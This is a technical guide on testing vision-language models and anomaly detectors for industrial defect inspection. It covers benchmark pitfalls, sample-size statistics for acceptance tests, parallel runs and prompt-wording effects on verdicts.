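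Multiple-choice questions also make the task easier, since the model only has to recognise the right answer among a few options. AD-Copilot chose the right description of a defect's position 76% of the time. When it had to draw boxes around the defects instead, the boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 in only 21% of cases. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD for using multiple-choice questions when inspectors ask open ones.

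### Detectors still lead on the basic verdict

The paper on EAGLE, the method that gives PatchCore's result to a language model, has a more useful comparison for judging only whether a part is defective. Peng and colleagues also ran PatchCore and five open language models separately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was given a reference image, was the best of the five on MVTec AD and on VisA, another public dataset, which includes circuit boards and capsules.

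The researchers report recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective parts flagged and the share of good parts passed. Together, these imply the following error rates, averaged over the products in each set:

| Test set | Model | Miss rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | PatchCore | 4% | 12% |
| MVTec AD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 12% |
| VisA | PatchCore | 20% | 4% |
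| VisA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39% | 9% |

At the same false-reject rate on MVTec AD, the language model missed about four times as many defective parts. On VisA it missed more defective parts and also rejected more good ones. The five language models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), so the results do not show how a large commercial model would do.

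PatchCore's near-perfect score on MVTec AD measures how reliably it ranks defective parts above good ones. Ranking doesn't require a threshold for rejecting parts, so a supplier who quotes a ranking score leaves out the hardest step, which is setting that threshold. When Peng and colleagues set one using only pictures of good parts, as a factory with no defect images would have to, PatchCore rejected one good part in eight.

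Helping a language model find a defect can reduce its errors but does not eliminate them. In the original MMAD tests, Jiang and colleagues drew a box around every true defect before showing the images to InternVL2-40B, an open model. Its accuracy at judging whether a part was defective rose from 64% to only 74%. When they instead described the defect's location and size in words, accuracy rose to 89%.

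### A harder test than MVTec AD

MVTec AD, a dataset from 2019, contains 5,354 pictures of fifteen objects and textures, such as screws, pills, zips and leather, and all 3,629 training pictures show items without defects, according to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023). Progress on it has almost stopped because there is little left to gain. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best methods often differ by less than one percentage point.

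MVTec AD 2, the successor to MVTec AD, has more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products, including transparent vials, shiny cans and heaps of overlapping wall plugs. In the images of rice, some plastic specks cover less than 0.1% of the image, according to *SuperAD* (2025). MVTec, the machine-vision company that made both datasets, withholds the answers for some of the test images and scores results on its own server. In a 2025 competition, the organisers allowed two submissions a week, which made it hard to tune a method to the test.

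The competition used the pixel F1-score, which combines precision and recall with equal weight and counts pixels instead of parts. Like the F2-score, it requires a fixed threshold. For a single product it converts directly to IoU:

IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

The table gives the average F1-score over the eight products, first under the lighting of the training images and then under a mix of familiar and new lighting:

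| Method | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD, a fast conventional detector | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, winner in 2025 | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD, May 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore's sharp drop in score looks worse than it is, because the measure changed along with the images. A detector can flag every bad part and still score poorly for how it outlines the defects. SuperADD has the highest average in a comparison by its developers (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026, *SuperADD*). It uses no text and, like PatchCore, stores vectors from good parts, but its vision-only encoder is much larger and it cuts the images into overlapping tiles.

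SuperADD's average combines very different scores. The method scored 88.5% on fabric, 26.4% on wall plugs and 11.6% on cans, which correspond to IoUs of 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06. Mixed lighting barely affected the fabric score but cut the can score to 0.4%. The can scores are therefore a better guide than the average for someone choosing a detector for drinks cans. Roming and colleagues also report that SuperADD often misses very thin scratches on metal and has trouble with missing material, such as a piece broken off a wall plug or an empty vial.

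The same competition had a track for vision-language models. Entrants had one to eight images of defect-free items per product and had to find both damage and logical defects, such as a bottle of orange juice with a cherry label. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report an average F1-score of 93.6% for the winner, this time counting whole images. WinCLIP scored 78.0%, only 0.7 percentage points above a random model.

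The random score is high because a large share of the test images show defects. A system that flags every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of defective images, so its F1-score is 2p / (1 + p). That gives 77.3% when about 63% of the images show a defect. On a production line where 0.5% of parts are defective, the same system would score 1%. The organisers also used whichever threshold gave each method its best score on the test images, which a factory can't do because it doesn't know in advance which parts are defective. To judge any F-score, an engineer needs to know what flagging every part would have scored.

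### Why scores fall on factory images

Baeuerle and colleagues think their models failed on the ultrasonic images because the training data contained nothing like them. The results fit this explanation, since the models did best on pets, which are common in training data, worse on MVTec AD and worst on ultrasound. But the things pictured also differed. A cat takes up much more of a picture than a void in a solder joint and is easier to tell from its surroundings. The researchers did not image the same defects with different methods, which would have isolated the effect of the imaging.

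Other results suggest that unfamiliar imaging is only part of the explanation. If Gemini had only lacked a description of what a void looks like in ultrasound, the longer prompt should have raised its score, but it lowered it. Training on industrial samples improved AD-Copilot's score on the basic verdict by only three points. Those samples were closer to the test images than ultrasound is to a photograph, so a model that struggles with unfamiliar images in general may still gain more from training on the exact imaging method in use.

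There is better evidence that public tests contain easier defects. For the MVTec AD comparison, Baeuerle and colleagues used only carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood, which they considered visually closest to electronic packages. These textures suit language models. In Peng and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 95% balanced accuracy on the five textures but 81% on the ten objects. PatchCore does better on objects, averaging 94% compared with 88% on textures. Gemini's score of 0.99 might therefore have been lower on the full set.

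Qwen's average recall was 84%, but its recall on screws was 55.5%. It missed almost half of the defective screws, while PatchCore missed about 6%. A fastener manufacturer who relied on the average would expect Qwen to miss far fewer defective screws than it did.

Difficulty can vary as much within a product as between products. SuperADD scored 79.2% on wall plugs in the public part of MVTec AD 2 and 26.4% in the part with withheld answers, under the same lighting as in training. Roming and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to subtler defects. They also used the public part while developing the method, which may have raised the public score, but their average over all eight products fell by only five points. A result on the same type of product a factory makes can still be a poor guide if the factory's defects are smaller than those in the test.

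Contamination is harder to assess. It occurs when a model's training data includes test images, or even their answers, so that a good score partly reflects memory. MVTec AD has been public since 2019, and developers of large models rarely publish a full list of their training data. Heckler-Kram and colleagues acknowledge in their competition report that they cannot verify whether the foundation models were trained on the test images.

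Having seen the test images in training does not seem to be enough for a model to answer correctly. The images in MMAD all came from public datasets, so GPT-4o could have been trained on many of them, but it scored only 69% on judging whether a product was defective. Familiarity with the products may still help a model that has not memorized any particular answer, which could explain some of Gemini's success on MVTec AD.

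Deliberate training on test data is a clearer problem. According to Jiang and colleagues, the developers of three specialised models, AnomalyR1, OmniAD and EMIT, trained them on part of MMAD's test data. EMIT scores 82.0% on MMAD, about 17 points above the general model InternVL3.5-8B. But on UniPCB, a separate benchmark for circuit boards, EMIT averages 56.1 and InternVL3.5-8B averages 55.6. AD-Copilot, which is level with EMIT on MMAD, scores 61.3 on UniPCB.

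EMIT seems to have learned the MMAD test better than the inspection task itself, although other explanations are possible. EMIT also had written notes about the products during the test, and such notes raised other models' averages by five to seven points. In addition, the comparison comes from the developers of a rival model. They kept MMAD's product categories out of their own training data, but they could not control what their starting model, Qwen2.5-VL, had already been trained on.

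The safest way to rule out contamination is to use images that have never left the factory, so Heckler-Kram and colleagues recommend testing models on proprietary images. Of the general-purpose language models discussed here, only Gemini 2.5 Pro has been tested this way, and it failed on one product in 2025. Neither that result nor a better MMAD score would establish how the newest models would do on such a test.

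## Testing a model on your own production line

Published scores carry over poorly to a factory's own production line, so the factory has to run its own acceptance test before it relies on a model. It can use methods from nondestructive testing, the practice of examining parts for flaws without damaging them. The best-known guide is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which includes many examples from aircraft engines. The guide is older than vision-language models and is not binding, but most of its advice on designing a test applies to them.

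The test goes as follows:

1. For each type of defect, work out the highest acceptable miss rate, and from that the number of defective parts to test.
2. Collect defective and good parts from every shift, batch and camera, and have several inspectors label them independently.
3. Lock the test parts away and use other parts to write the prompt and choose the threshold.
4. Fix the model version, prompt, image processing and threshold.
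5. Run the test, count the misses for each defect type and the false rejects, and repeat some inspections to see whether the verdicts change.
6. Run the model beside the existing inspection for a while before it controls the reject gate.

### Setting the allowed miss rate

A missed scratch may cost a refund and a missed crack a recall, so each defect type needs its own limit:

allowed miss rate = acceptable misses per year / defective parts made per year

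The acceptable number of misses depends on the harm each one does. If a missed scratch costs €20 in refunds and the factory will spend €14,400 a year on those refunds, it can accept 720 misses a year. The limit also depends on later checks. If no more than 6 cracked parts a year may reach customers, and a leak test catches half of the cracked parts that the camera station misses, the station can miss 12 a year. If a miss could injure someone, the limit has to come from a safety analysis instead of a budget.

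Suppose the 50 defective parts a day on the earlier example line are 5 with cracks, 15 with a missing clip and 30 with scratches, and the line runs 240 days a year:

| Defect | Made per year | Acceptable misses per year | Allowed miss rate | Defective parts to test, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 1,200 | 12 | 1% | 299 |
| Missing clip | 3,600 | 72 | 2% | 149 |
| Scratch | 7,200 | 720 | 10% | 29 |

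An overall recall figure cannot replace these limits. The example system has a recall of 95%, which it could reach by finding every scratch and every missing clip but only half the cracks. The study from Bosch and Karlsruhe has this weakness because Baeuerle and colleagues pooled voids, cracks and delaminations of every size in their 32 defective images.

### How many defective parts the test needs

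The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. If a model misses a share p of all defective parts of one type, and the test parts are independent of one another, its chance of finding all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the test needs enough parts to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p

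For a miss-rate limit of 1%, n is 299, so a model right at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing by luck. By the same formula, a model that found all 32 of 32 defective parts could still have a miss rate of about 9%. If 11 of the 32 had one type of defect, finding all 11 would only show that the miss rate for that type was below 24%.

The test can also allow some misses if it uses more parts. The binomial distribution gives these numbers:

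| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good model is more likely to pass the larger tests. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 74% chance of passing the 299-part test and a 92% chance of passing the 473-part test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% also meets the limit, but it would fail either test more often than not.

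The engineer has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test. In *Data Points*, a statistics column from the standards organisation ASTM, an inspector who misses one of 29 flaws may try 17 more, and passes by finding all of them. A total of 45 out of 46 meets the requirement for a test planned with 46 flaws, but here the inspector could also have passed by finding all of the first 29. With both ways to pass, an inspector who finds exactly 90% of flaws has a 7.2% chance of passing, not 5%. Extending the test again after each miss would raise that chance further.

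The test also needs enough good parts to measure the false-reject rate, because a model that flagged every part would miss no defects. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many unflawed inspection sites as flawed ones, and at least 100 if the false-reject rate has to be below 1%. However, 100 good parts without a false reject would only show that the rate is below 3%. Good parts are easy to collect, so a larger test is practical. A rate of 2% measured on 10,000 good parts is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points, and inspectors only have to examine the parts that the model flags. NIST, the US standards institute, has published methods for calculating confidence bounds for both detection and false-alarm rates.

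### Collecting and labelling the parts

Anything that varies in production should vary in the test. The handbook lists lighting, image size, brightness and contrast among the factors to consider, and it warns against testing only the most capable inspector. The equivalent mistake with a model is to photograph every test part with the newest camera and a freshly cleaned lens. If 299 cracked parts are spread evenly over three cameras, each camera gets about 100, which is enough to show that its own miss rate is below 3%.

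The reject bin contains only defects that the existing inspection can find, so a fair test also needs customer returns, parts that failed at a later stage, and passed parts found to be defective under a microscope or by another more thorough method. Testers should photograph parts before anyone circles the defect or attaches a label, because the model may respond to the mark.

More than one inspector should label the parts, each without seeing the others' labels or the model's output. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study in which an inspector working without computer assistance found only 60% of the cracks. If three such inspectors missed cracks independently, all three would miss the same 6.4% of them (0.4³). The true share would probably be higher, since a faint crack is hard for everyone to see.

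When inspectors disagree about a part, the factory should measure it if possible, for example by checking the length of a scratch against the drawing or cutting a casting open. Otherwise a senior inspector can decide from the written specification. Parts that remain doubtful should stay in the test but be reported separately, because removing them would make the test easier than production. After the test, inspectors will want to recheck the labels that the model disagreed with. They should also recheck a sample of the labels it agreed with, because otherwise the corrections can only raise its score.

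### Why ten pictures of a crack count as one

A factory that photographs 30 cracked parts ten times each has 300 pictures but only 30 cracks. Finding all 30 would support a miss rate below 9.5%, which is not enough for the 1% limit. The Department of Defense explains the error of counting repeat pictures as separate cracks with a barrel of apples. If five people look at one apple and agree that it is red, they have learned no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than one person would have.

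Repeated pictures do add a little if lighting or position changes the verdict. A standard formula for the effective number of parts is

effective number = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of parts, m the number of pictures of each, and r the correlation between verdicts on the same part. With 30 parts, ten pictures each and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 pictures are worth about 37 parts. The same problem affects different parts with a common cause. Fifty castings with the same crack from the same worn mould are closer to one defect than to fifty.

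### Artificial defects

At five cracks a day, collecting 299 takes about 60 working days. For a defect that occurs once a week, collecting that many takes nearly six years, so the factory will want to make some defects deliberately. This problem is familiar in nondestructive testing, where *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that test samples with representative flaws are costly.

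Tests on artificial defects can overestimate or underestimate how well a system finds real ones. The Department of Defense warns that cracks grown under unrealistic conditions can make a test "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Notches cut by electric discharge are good enough for checking that an eddy-current scan covers the whole part, but not for measuring how the system responds to real fatigue cracks. Small flaws are also hard to make and often come out larger than intended, so test sets tend to contain too many big ones.

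A scratch made with a scribing tool is artificial, but the station still photographs it with its real lamp, lens and camera. A defect that software adds to an existing image skips that step, so it cannot show whether the station's lighting reveals that kind of defect. Both are useful for finding failures. An engineer learns something important for little money if the model misses a large artificial scratch, but much less if the model finds it.

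An engineer has to compare artificial defects with real ones before giving the artificial ones more weight in a test. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, a NASA document by Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), defines a transfer function for this purpose, which relates the signal from one kind of flaw to the signal from another of the same size. An inspection station could similarly compare the anomaly scores of real and artificial scratches. Until those scores agree, the engineer should report the results for real and artificial defects separately.

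### Separating the test parts and fixing the system

Engineers will try many prompts, reference images and thresholds, and need labelled parts to compare them. If they use the test parts for this, they will select partly for luck. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true miss rate of 5%, and a prompt passes if it catches all 59 defective parts in the test. Each has less than a 5% chance of passing, but if they miss parts independently, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Similar prompts tend to miss the same parts, which lowers that chance, but the winning prompt's score will still make it look better than it is.

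The factory needs one set of images for development and a separate test set that nobody opens until the design is final. All images of a part belong in the same set, as do images of parts from the same batch where possible. Reference images must come from the development set. Anyone who has seen the test defects should not write the prompt, because a phrase such as "look closely at the lower left corner" can unintentionally reveal where those defects are.

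Kompanets and colleagues show how hard it is to keep test images completely separate from training and tuning. They kept all 239 of their test images out of training but divided the other images at random, so the detector may have trained on different photographs of the same bridges. They also appear to have chosen the detection threshold using its error rates on the test images.

Before opening the sealed set, the engineer records everything that can affect a verdict. For a vision-language model, this includes the exact model version, the prompt and reference images, the settings that control randomness, the cropping and compression of pictures, the threshold, and the code that extracts a verdict from the answer. Recording a name such as "latest" is not enough, because the supplier can change which version it refers to. The Department of Defense advises against changing the tested settings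 without a new demonstration. A team that fails the test and then adjusts the prompt needs new test parts, because the old ones have become development data.

### Measuring detection by defect size

A single miss rate for scratches depends on how many of them are long. Nondestructive testing deals with this by fitting a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a defect as a function of its size. The inspector examines flaws of known size and records each as a hit or a miss. A statistician then usually fits the curve

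ln[ POD / (1 − POD) ] = b₀ + b₁ × ln(a)

where a is the size of the defect and b₀ and b₁ are the numbers that make the recorded hits and misses most likely. A positive b₁ means that larger defects are easier to find. Koshti (2019) identifies ASTM E2862 as a standard for this analysis that is consistent with the military handbook.

Engineers usually summarise the curve with a90, the size at which the system finds 90% of defects. This is a best estimate, and about half the time the true size is larger. A more cautious figure, a90/95, is set to exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) describes it as best practice. The handbook recommends at least 60 flaws for hit-or-miss results, and 120 for a noticeably more precise estimate. Flaws that the system always finds or always misses add little information, so most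 of the test flaws should be sizes it finds only some of the time.

Kompanets and colleagues applied the method to an AI detector trained on cracks, rather than to a vision-language model. They estimated b₀ = −1.890 and b₁ = 0.858 from 239 photographs of steel bridges, with crack length in millimetres. By this curve, the detector finds half of all cracks 9 mm long and 90% of those about 117 mm long. Two published curves for human inspectors reach 90% at about 139 mm and 372 mm.

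The comparison probably favours the detector. The researchers selected photographs in which inspectors had marked the crack's length on the steel, so people had already found every crack in the test, and the marks may have helped the detector. A detection also counted if the predicted box covered at least 80% of the true one, so a box around the whole picture would have counted. When the threshold was set low to avoid misses, the detector raised false alarms in 20% of the images. All of the images contained cracks, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms on undamaged steel.

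Their result on image resolution is the most useful for a factory. In a second model that included pixels per millimetre, the 90% size was about 370 mm at 1.5 pixels per millimetre, 160 mm at 3, and 20 mm at 17. The last figure is uncertain, because a separate curve fitted only to images with 4 to 30 pixels per millimetre gives a 90% size of about 69 mm. Still, an engineer who fits such a curve can estimate whether a better lens would reduce the miss rate more than further work on the prompt.

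An engineer should look at both ends of a fitted curve. One of the two human curves gives a 38% chance of detecting a crack of length zero. Either the inspection raises many false alarms or the formula does not suit very small cracks. Comparing the 90% sizes of two systems also makes little sense unless they have the same false-reject rate. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) therefore set three detection methods to a false-alarm rate of 3% before comparing them.

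When only one flaw size matters, the 29-of-29 rule is a simpler test. The system has to find all 29 flaws of the same type and size. Passing shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, because a system that detects 90% of such flaws would pass only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). This is the same test as the 10% row of the earlier table. According to AFGROW, a website on crack growth, NASA has used this kind of test to qualify vendors, while the US Air Force prefers the whole curve. The rule supports a claim about larger defects only if they are easier to find, which is not certain for a vision model. Kompanets and colleagues suggest that a detector could mistake a very long crack for background.

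Neither method makes 90% detection the right target for a factory, because it means missing 10% of defects, ten times the limit for cracks in the example. A curve also needs a defect size that someone can measure unambiguously, such as the length of a scratch. A missing clip has no such size, so a count of hits and misses is enough.

Koshti and colleagues offer a method for fewer than 29 flaws, but it requires a signal that grows with flaw size. It might work with a conventional anomaly detector's score if the engineer first checks that larger defects score higher. The method excludes hit-or-miss data, so it will not work with a language model that answers only "pass" or "flag".

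### Checking whether the verdict repeats

Manufacturers check human inspectors by having them judge the same parts more than once. In a common design, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times, in random order and without knowing which parts they have seen before. Repeatability is how often an inspector agrees with their own earlier verdict, and reproducibility is how often different inspectors agree with one another. The Department of Defense cautions that people use these terms differently, so a report should define both.

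Raw agreement looks too good when most parts are fine. Suppose two inspectors judge 1,000 parts. Both flag the same 10, each flags another 10 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 970. They agree on 98% of the parts, but on only 10 of the 30 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

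Each inspector flags 2% of the parts, so the chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or 0.961. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is 0.49. These labels are too unreliable to test a model against a 1% limit.

Testing a model requires two versions of the study. In the first, the engineer sends the same image file several times to isolate the model's randomness. A conventional detector should give practically the same score each time, but a language model's words are often selected partly at random, so its verdict can change. Reducing this randomness makes the results more consistent, though a hosted model's output may still vary slightly. In the second version, someone removes each part, puts it back and photographs it again, which adds the effects of position, lighting and the camera.

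Even if a model gives the same answer ten times for one part, the chance of a different answer could still be as high as 26%. A better test is to inspect several hundred parts a few times each, including many borderline ones, and report how often the verdict changes.

Repeated runs on the same part should not improve the test score. A model that flags a certain cracked part 60% of the time will flag it at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, but on the production line it gets one attempt. The miss rate should come from the first verdict on each part, or from the voting rule if the station will use one.

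Voting improves detection only for defects that the model already finds more than half the time. Taking the majority of three independent answers raises a detection rate of 80% to 90%, but lowers a rate of 40% to 35%. It also triples the computation.

### Scoring outlines part by part

If the model outlines defects, the engineer may also want to know how accurate the outlines are. Researchers often pool the pixels from all test images into one IoU, which gives large defects most of the weight. Suppose a model outlines a 9,900-pixel stain on one part perfectly and misses a 100-pixel crack on another. The pooled IoU is 9,900 / 10,000, or 99%, even though one of the two defective parts would pass inspection.

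Dong, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Centric Multi-Task Learning for Detection and Segmentation of Industrial Surface Defects*, give a similar example with a pooled score of 95%. They propose a sample-level IoU, which calculates the score for each image separately and then takes the average:

sample-level IoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoUₘ) / m

The stain would score 1 and the crack 0, for an average of 50%. Good parts that the model correctly passes don't count toward the average, because they have no defect pixels and their IoU would be 0 / 0.

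Anyone who adopts the measure should say whether the average includes good parts that the model flags. Dong and colleagues first describe an average over defective parts only, but their formula also includes flagged good parts, each with a score of zero. Their results seem to leave those parts out. They report 60.4% for U-Net, a standard segmentation network. It flagged about 83 good images in a test with 110 defective ones, so its score under the formula could not exceed 110 / 193, or 57%.

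Even a sample-level score does not replace the miss rate. On the same test set, the researchers' model had a higher sample-level IoU than U-Net (62.1% against 60.4%), but it missed 16 of the 110 defective images, while U-Net missed 11. The researchers' model also rejected about 28 fewer good images. Which model is better depends on how serious a missed defect is compared with rejecting a good part, which IoU does not measure.

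### Running beside the existing inspection

A model that passes the test should next inspect every part on the line while the existing system keeps control of the reject gate. This parallel run should cover every shift and product variant and at least one cycle of cleaning and tool changes. Operators should not see the model's verdicts, so that the two inspections stay independent. The software records each picture, verdict and response time, along with any answer that arrives too late or that the software cannot read.

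Inspectors then examine every part that either system flagged. This gives a good estimate of the false-reject rate under real conditions. Misses are harder to measure, because nobody examines the parts that both systems pass.

You can use the overlap between the two systems to estimate how many defective parts both missed. Suppose that in 20 days the existing inspection finds 950 defective parts and the model finds 900, including 870 that the existing inspection also found. Together they have found 980. If they miss parts independently, the total number of defective parts is about 950 × 900 / 870, or 983, so about three got past both. The real number of missed parts is probably higher, because a defect that is hard for one system to detect tends to be hard for the other.

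Checking a random sample of passed parts gives only limited assurance. If inspectors check 3,000 parts that both systems passed and find no defects, the share of defective parts among those passed is below about 0.1%. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, that still allows up to ten missed parts daily, or a fifth of all the defective parts in the example. Thousands of clean parts from an ordinary week therefore cannot replace the 299 cracked ones. If the parallel run reveals a type of defect that was not in the test, that type needs its own limit and set of parts before the model takes over the gate.

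## Wording the question and checking the written answer

Rewording the prompt can change a model's verdict on the same picture, so an acceptance test covers only the prompt it used. The model can also write a report, which may give the wrong repair or urgency even when the verdict is right. Conventional anomaly detectors output a score, so both problems are new to a factory that has used only those.

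### A leading question can hide a defect

The clearest example comes from *RobustMAD*, a benchmark by researchers in Singapore. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, an image of a damaged cable and asked, "Does the object in the image have any defects?" The model's answer described exposed, frayed copper wires at the centre-right. When they wrote "Confirm that there are no major defects in the object shown" instead, the answer confirmed there were none and described intact insulation and properly bundled conductors. An inspection station relying on that answer would miss the defect.

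This is a single picture, and the researchers do not report how often a request for confirmation reverses a correct answer. A false statement in the prompt can also reverse a correct answer. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), three models compared a bottle with a reference image, and all found a chip in its rim. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the bottle was not chipped, the probability of the answer "yes, defective" fell from 98.8% to 10.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 96.8% to 17.6% for Clef, so both passed the bottle. The third model, d3, still flagged it, with a probability of 87.5%.

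An engineer should therefore be wary of adding an operator's note or an earlier station's verdict to the prompt. In EAGLE, PatchCore's false alarm on a piece of wood biased the language model's answer in the same way.

Asking for a verdict, and where it comes in the answer, can also affect which defects a model reports. *RealityBench* (2026), which uses simulated pictures of installation work, tested 150 items with the verdict first, with the verdict last and with no verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported fewer defects when the verdict came last, and about half as many when the prompt asked only for a description. Gemma 4 31B also reported fewer missing bolts and flashings when the prompt didn't ask for a verdict. The other models' reports changed no more than they did between two runs of the same prompt. A station that asks only for a description and searches it for defect words could therefore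 miss more defects than one that also asks for a verdict.

### What small models get wrong

*RobustMAD* focuses on models small enough to run on site, so that a factory does not have to send product images to an outside service. It uses 410 images of 20 kinds of product from MVTec AD and VisA, with 11 multiple-choice questions and 18 open ones per image (4,510 and 7,380 in total). It also includes two commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, for reference.

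The table shows the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers for six of the eleven models:

| Model | Defects, one image | Defects, with reference image | Defects in electrical parts, one image | Defects, one blurred or dark image | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 39.4 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.5 | 61.3 | 54.4 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.6 | 84.9 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 86.0 |
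| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 74.1 | 79.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1 | 86.8 | 76.3 | 85.6 | 97.1 |

These figures cannot be converted to miss rates. Each defect question has five options and requires the model to identify both the defect and its position or likely effect, so a model that detects a crack but selects the wrong corner gets no credit.

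Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered only 61.3% of the single-image defect questions about cables, transistors and circuit boards, compared with 80.3% for the other products. It scored 96% on general questions about what these electrical parts were and what they looked like. A demonstration in which a model correctly names a component is therefore poor evidence that it can find defects such as a bent pin.

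A reference image improved the scores of six models and lowered those of five. Qwen3-VL-4B gained eight points, while the larger Qwen3-VL-8B lost two. An engineer can only find out whether a reference image helps the chosen model by testing that model with and without one.

The unanswerable questions are about something not in the picture, such as the colours of a fire extinguisher when the image shows a bottle. Most of the small models scored below 65% on them. When a free-text answer was required, Phi-3.5-Vision gave a voltage rating for a medicine capsule. A factory could accidentally cause the same error by using a prompt about a bottle's cap on a variant that has no cap.

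The researchers blurred half the images in software and darkened the rest to imitate a moving line in poor light. Across all questions, the small models lost between 0.8 and 2.4 points. The blur spread each point in the image over 12 pixels, which would nearly erase a scratch 2 pixels wide running across the direction of motion. The modest losses suggest that most defects in the set are much larger than that, so the result is weak evidence that the models can detect fine scratches under these conditions.

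The results for open questions are less certain, because GPT-5 helped write the questions and reference answers and also graded the models' replies. On a scale of 1 to 5, it gave Qwen3-VL-4B an average of 3.12, Gemini 3 Flash 3.71 and GPT-5 Nano 2.73, so it did not obviously favour its own model family. Twelve people spent about 560 hours checking the questions and reference answers. Five others reviewed about 370 of the grades and agreed with 93.8% of them, but they saw GPT-5's grade and reasons first, which makes it easy to agree. Gemini 3 Flash also regraded all of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers, and its overall grades were mostly close to GPT-5's, with a weighted kappa of 0.88. The researchers acknowledge they have not yet used real inspection logs or feedback from professional inspectors.

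### Telling a detector what to ignore

*A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (Samele, Lomurno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors follow written instructions about which part or deviation matters. The detectors were AnomalyGPT, which contains a language model, and LogSAD and AA-CLIP, which both use CLIP. The paper measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen defective image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

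The first experiment changed only the prompt on MVTec AD. In zero-shot use, AnomalyGPT scored 97.4% with its original prompt. Paraphrasing the prompt, removing its list of possible defects or removing its description of a normal part did not change the score. Only removing the object's name lowered it, to 82.6%. LogSAD's score did not change with any wording, and AA-CLIP's varied by less than half a point.

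Stable scores are welcome if someone merely rephrases a question. They are a bad sign if the new wording contains an instruction, and the next test bears this out. The researchers asked for an inspection of one component, such as the grey wire in a cable, and counted images with damage only elsewhere as good. The table gives the AUROC before and after they added those images:

| Detector | Only undamaged products count as good | Products damaged elsewhere also count as good |
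|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 90.3% | 66.3% |
| AA-CLIP | 79.1% | 64.7% |
| LogSAD | 97.6% | 73.0% |
| LogSAD with a mask | 73.6% | 65.1% |

All three detectors reacted to damage on the cable's outer insulation, although the prompt asked only about the grey wire. To correct this, Samele and colleagues gave LogSAD a mask that keeps only patches that match the chosen component's name better than the other components' names. They say this restores instruction-following, because the score then drops by 8.5 points instead of 24.6. But both scores are lower with the mask, so an engineer would still do better without it. The mask failed where components overlapped or where a defect changed a component's colour so much that it no longer matched its name. It did help when the prompt named three components, raising the harder score from 91.8% to 95.0%.

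The last test used 152 photographs of assembled electrical panels, 53 of them with faults such as swapped cable colours or a missing screw. With a separate prompt for each type of fault, AnomalyGPT scored 71.2%, LogSAD 50.5% and AA-CLIP 31.5%. AA-CLIP's score was below 50%, which means it tended to rate good panels as more anomalous than faulty ones. All three scored somewhat higher with a general prompt, although the researchers averaged those results differently. AnomalyGPT also did worse with detailed wording than with a minimal prompt, much as Gemini scored lower on the Bosch images with a longer prompt.

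Image size may explain part of the failure on the panels. The researchers shrank pictures from 1,920 pixels wide to 224, which reduced a screw head 20 pixels wide to just over 2. They also left out general-purpose multimodal language models because they don't produce heat maps. The newest of these models may follow such instructions better.

A factory with a fixed camera and fixture can more simply crop the picture to the component that matters. Software can apply any size limit to the outline, as with SAM, so the model does not need to handle the exception.

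### Reports with the wrong code or urgency

General-purpose models write fluent maintenance reports that contain incorrect maintenance codes, wrong urgency ratings and references to procedures that do not exist, according to *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026). The paper takes this claim from earlier literature and does not measure those errors separately. In the paper's own experiment on 70 test images of wind-turbine blades, GPT-4V was given only the image and had a hallucination rate of 65%, which appears to mean the share of incorrect statements in its reports.

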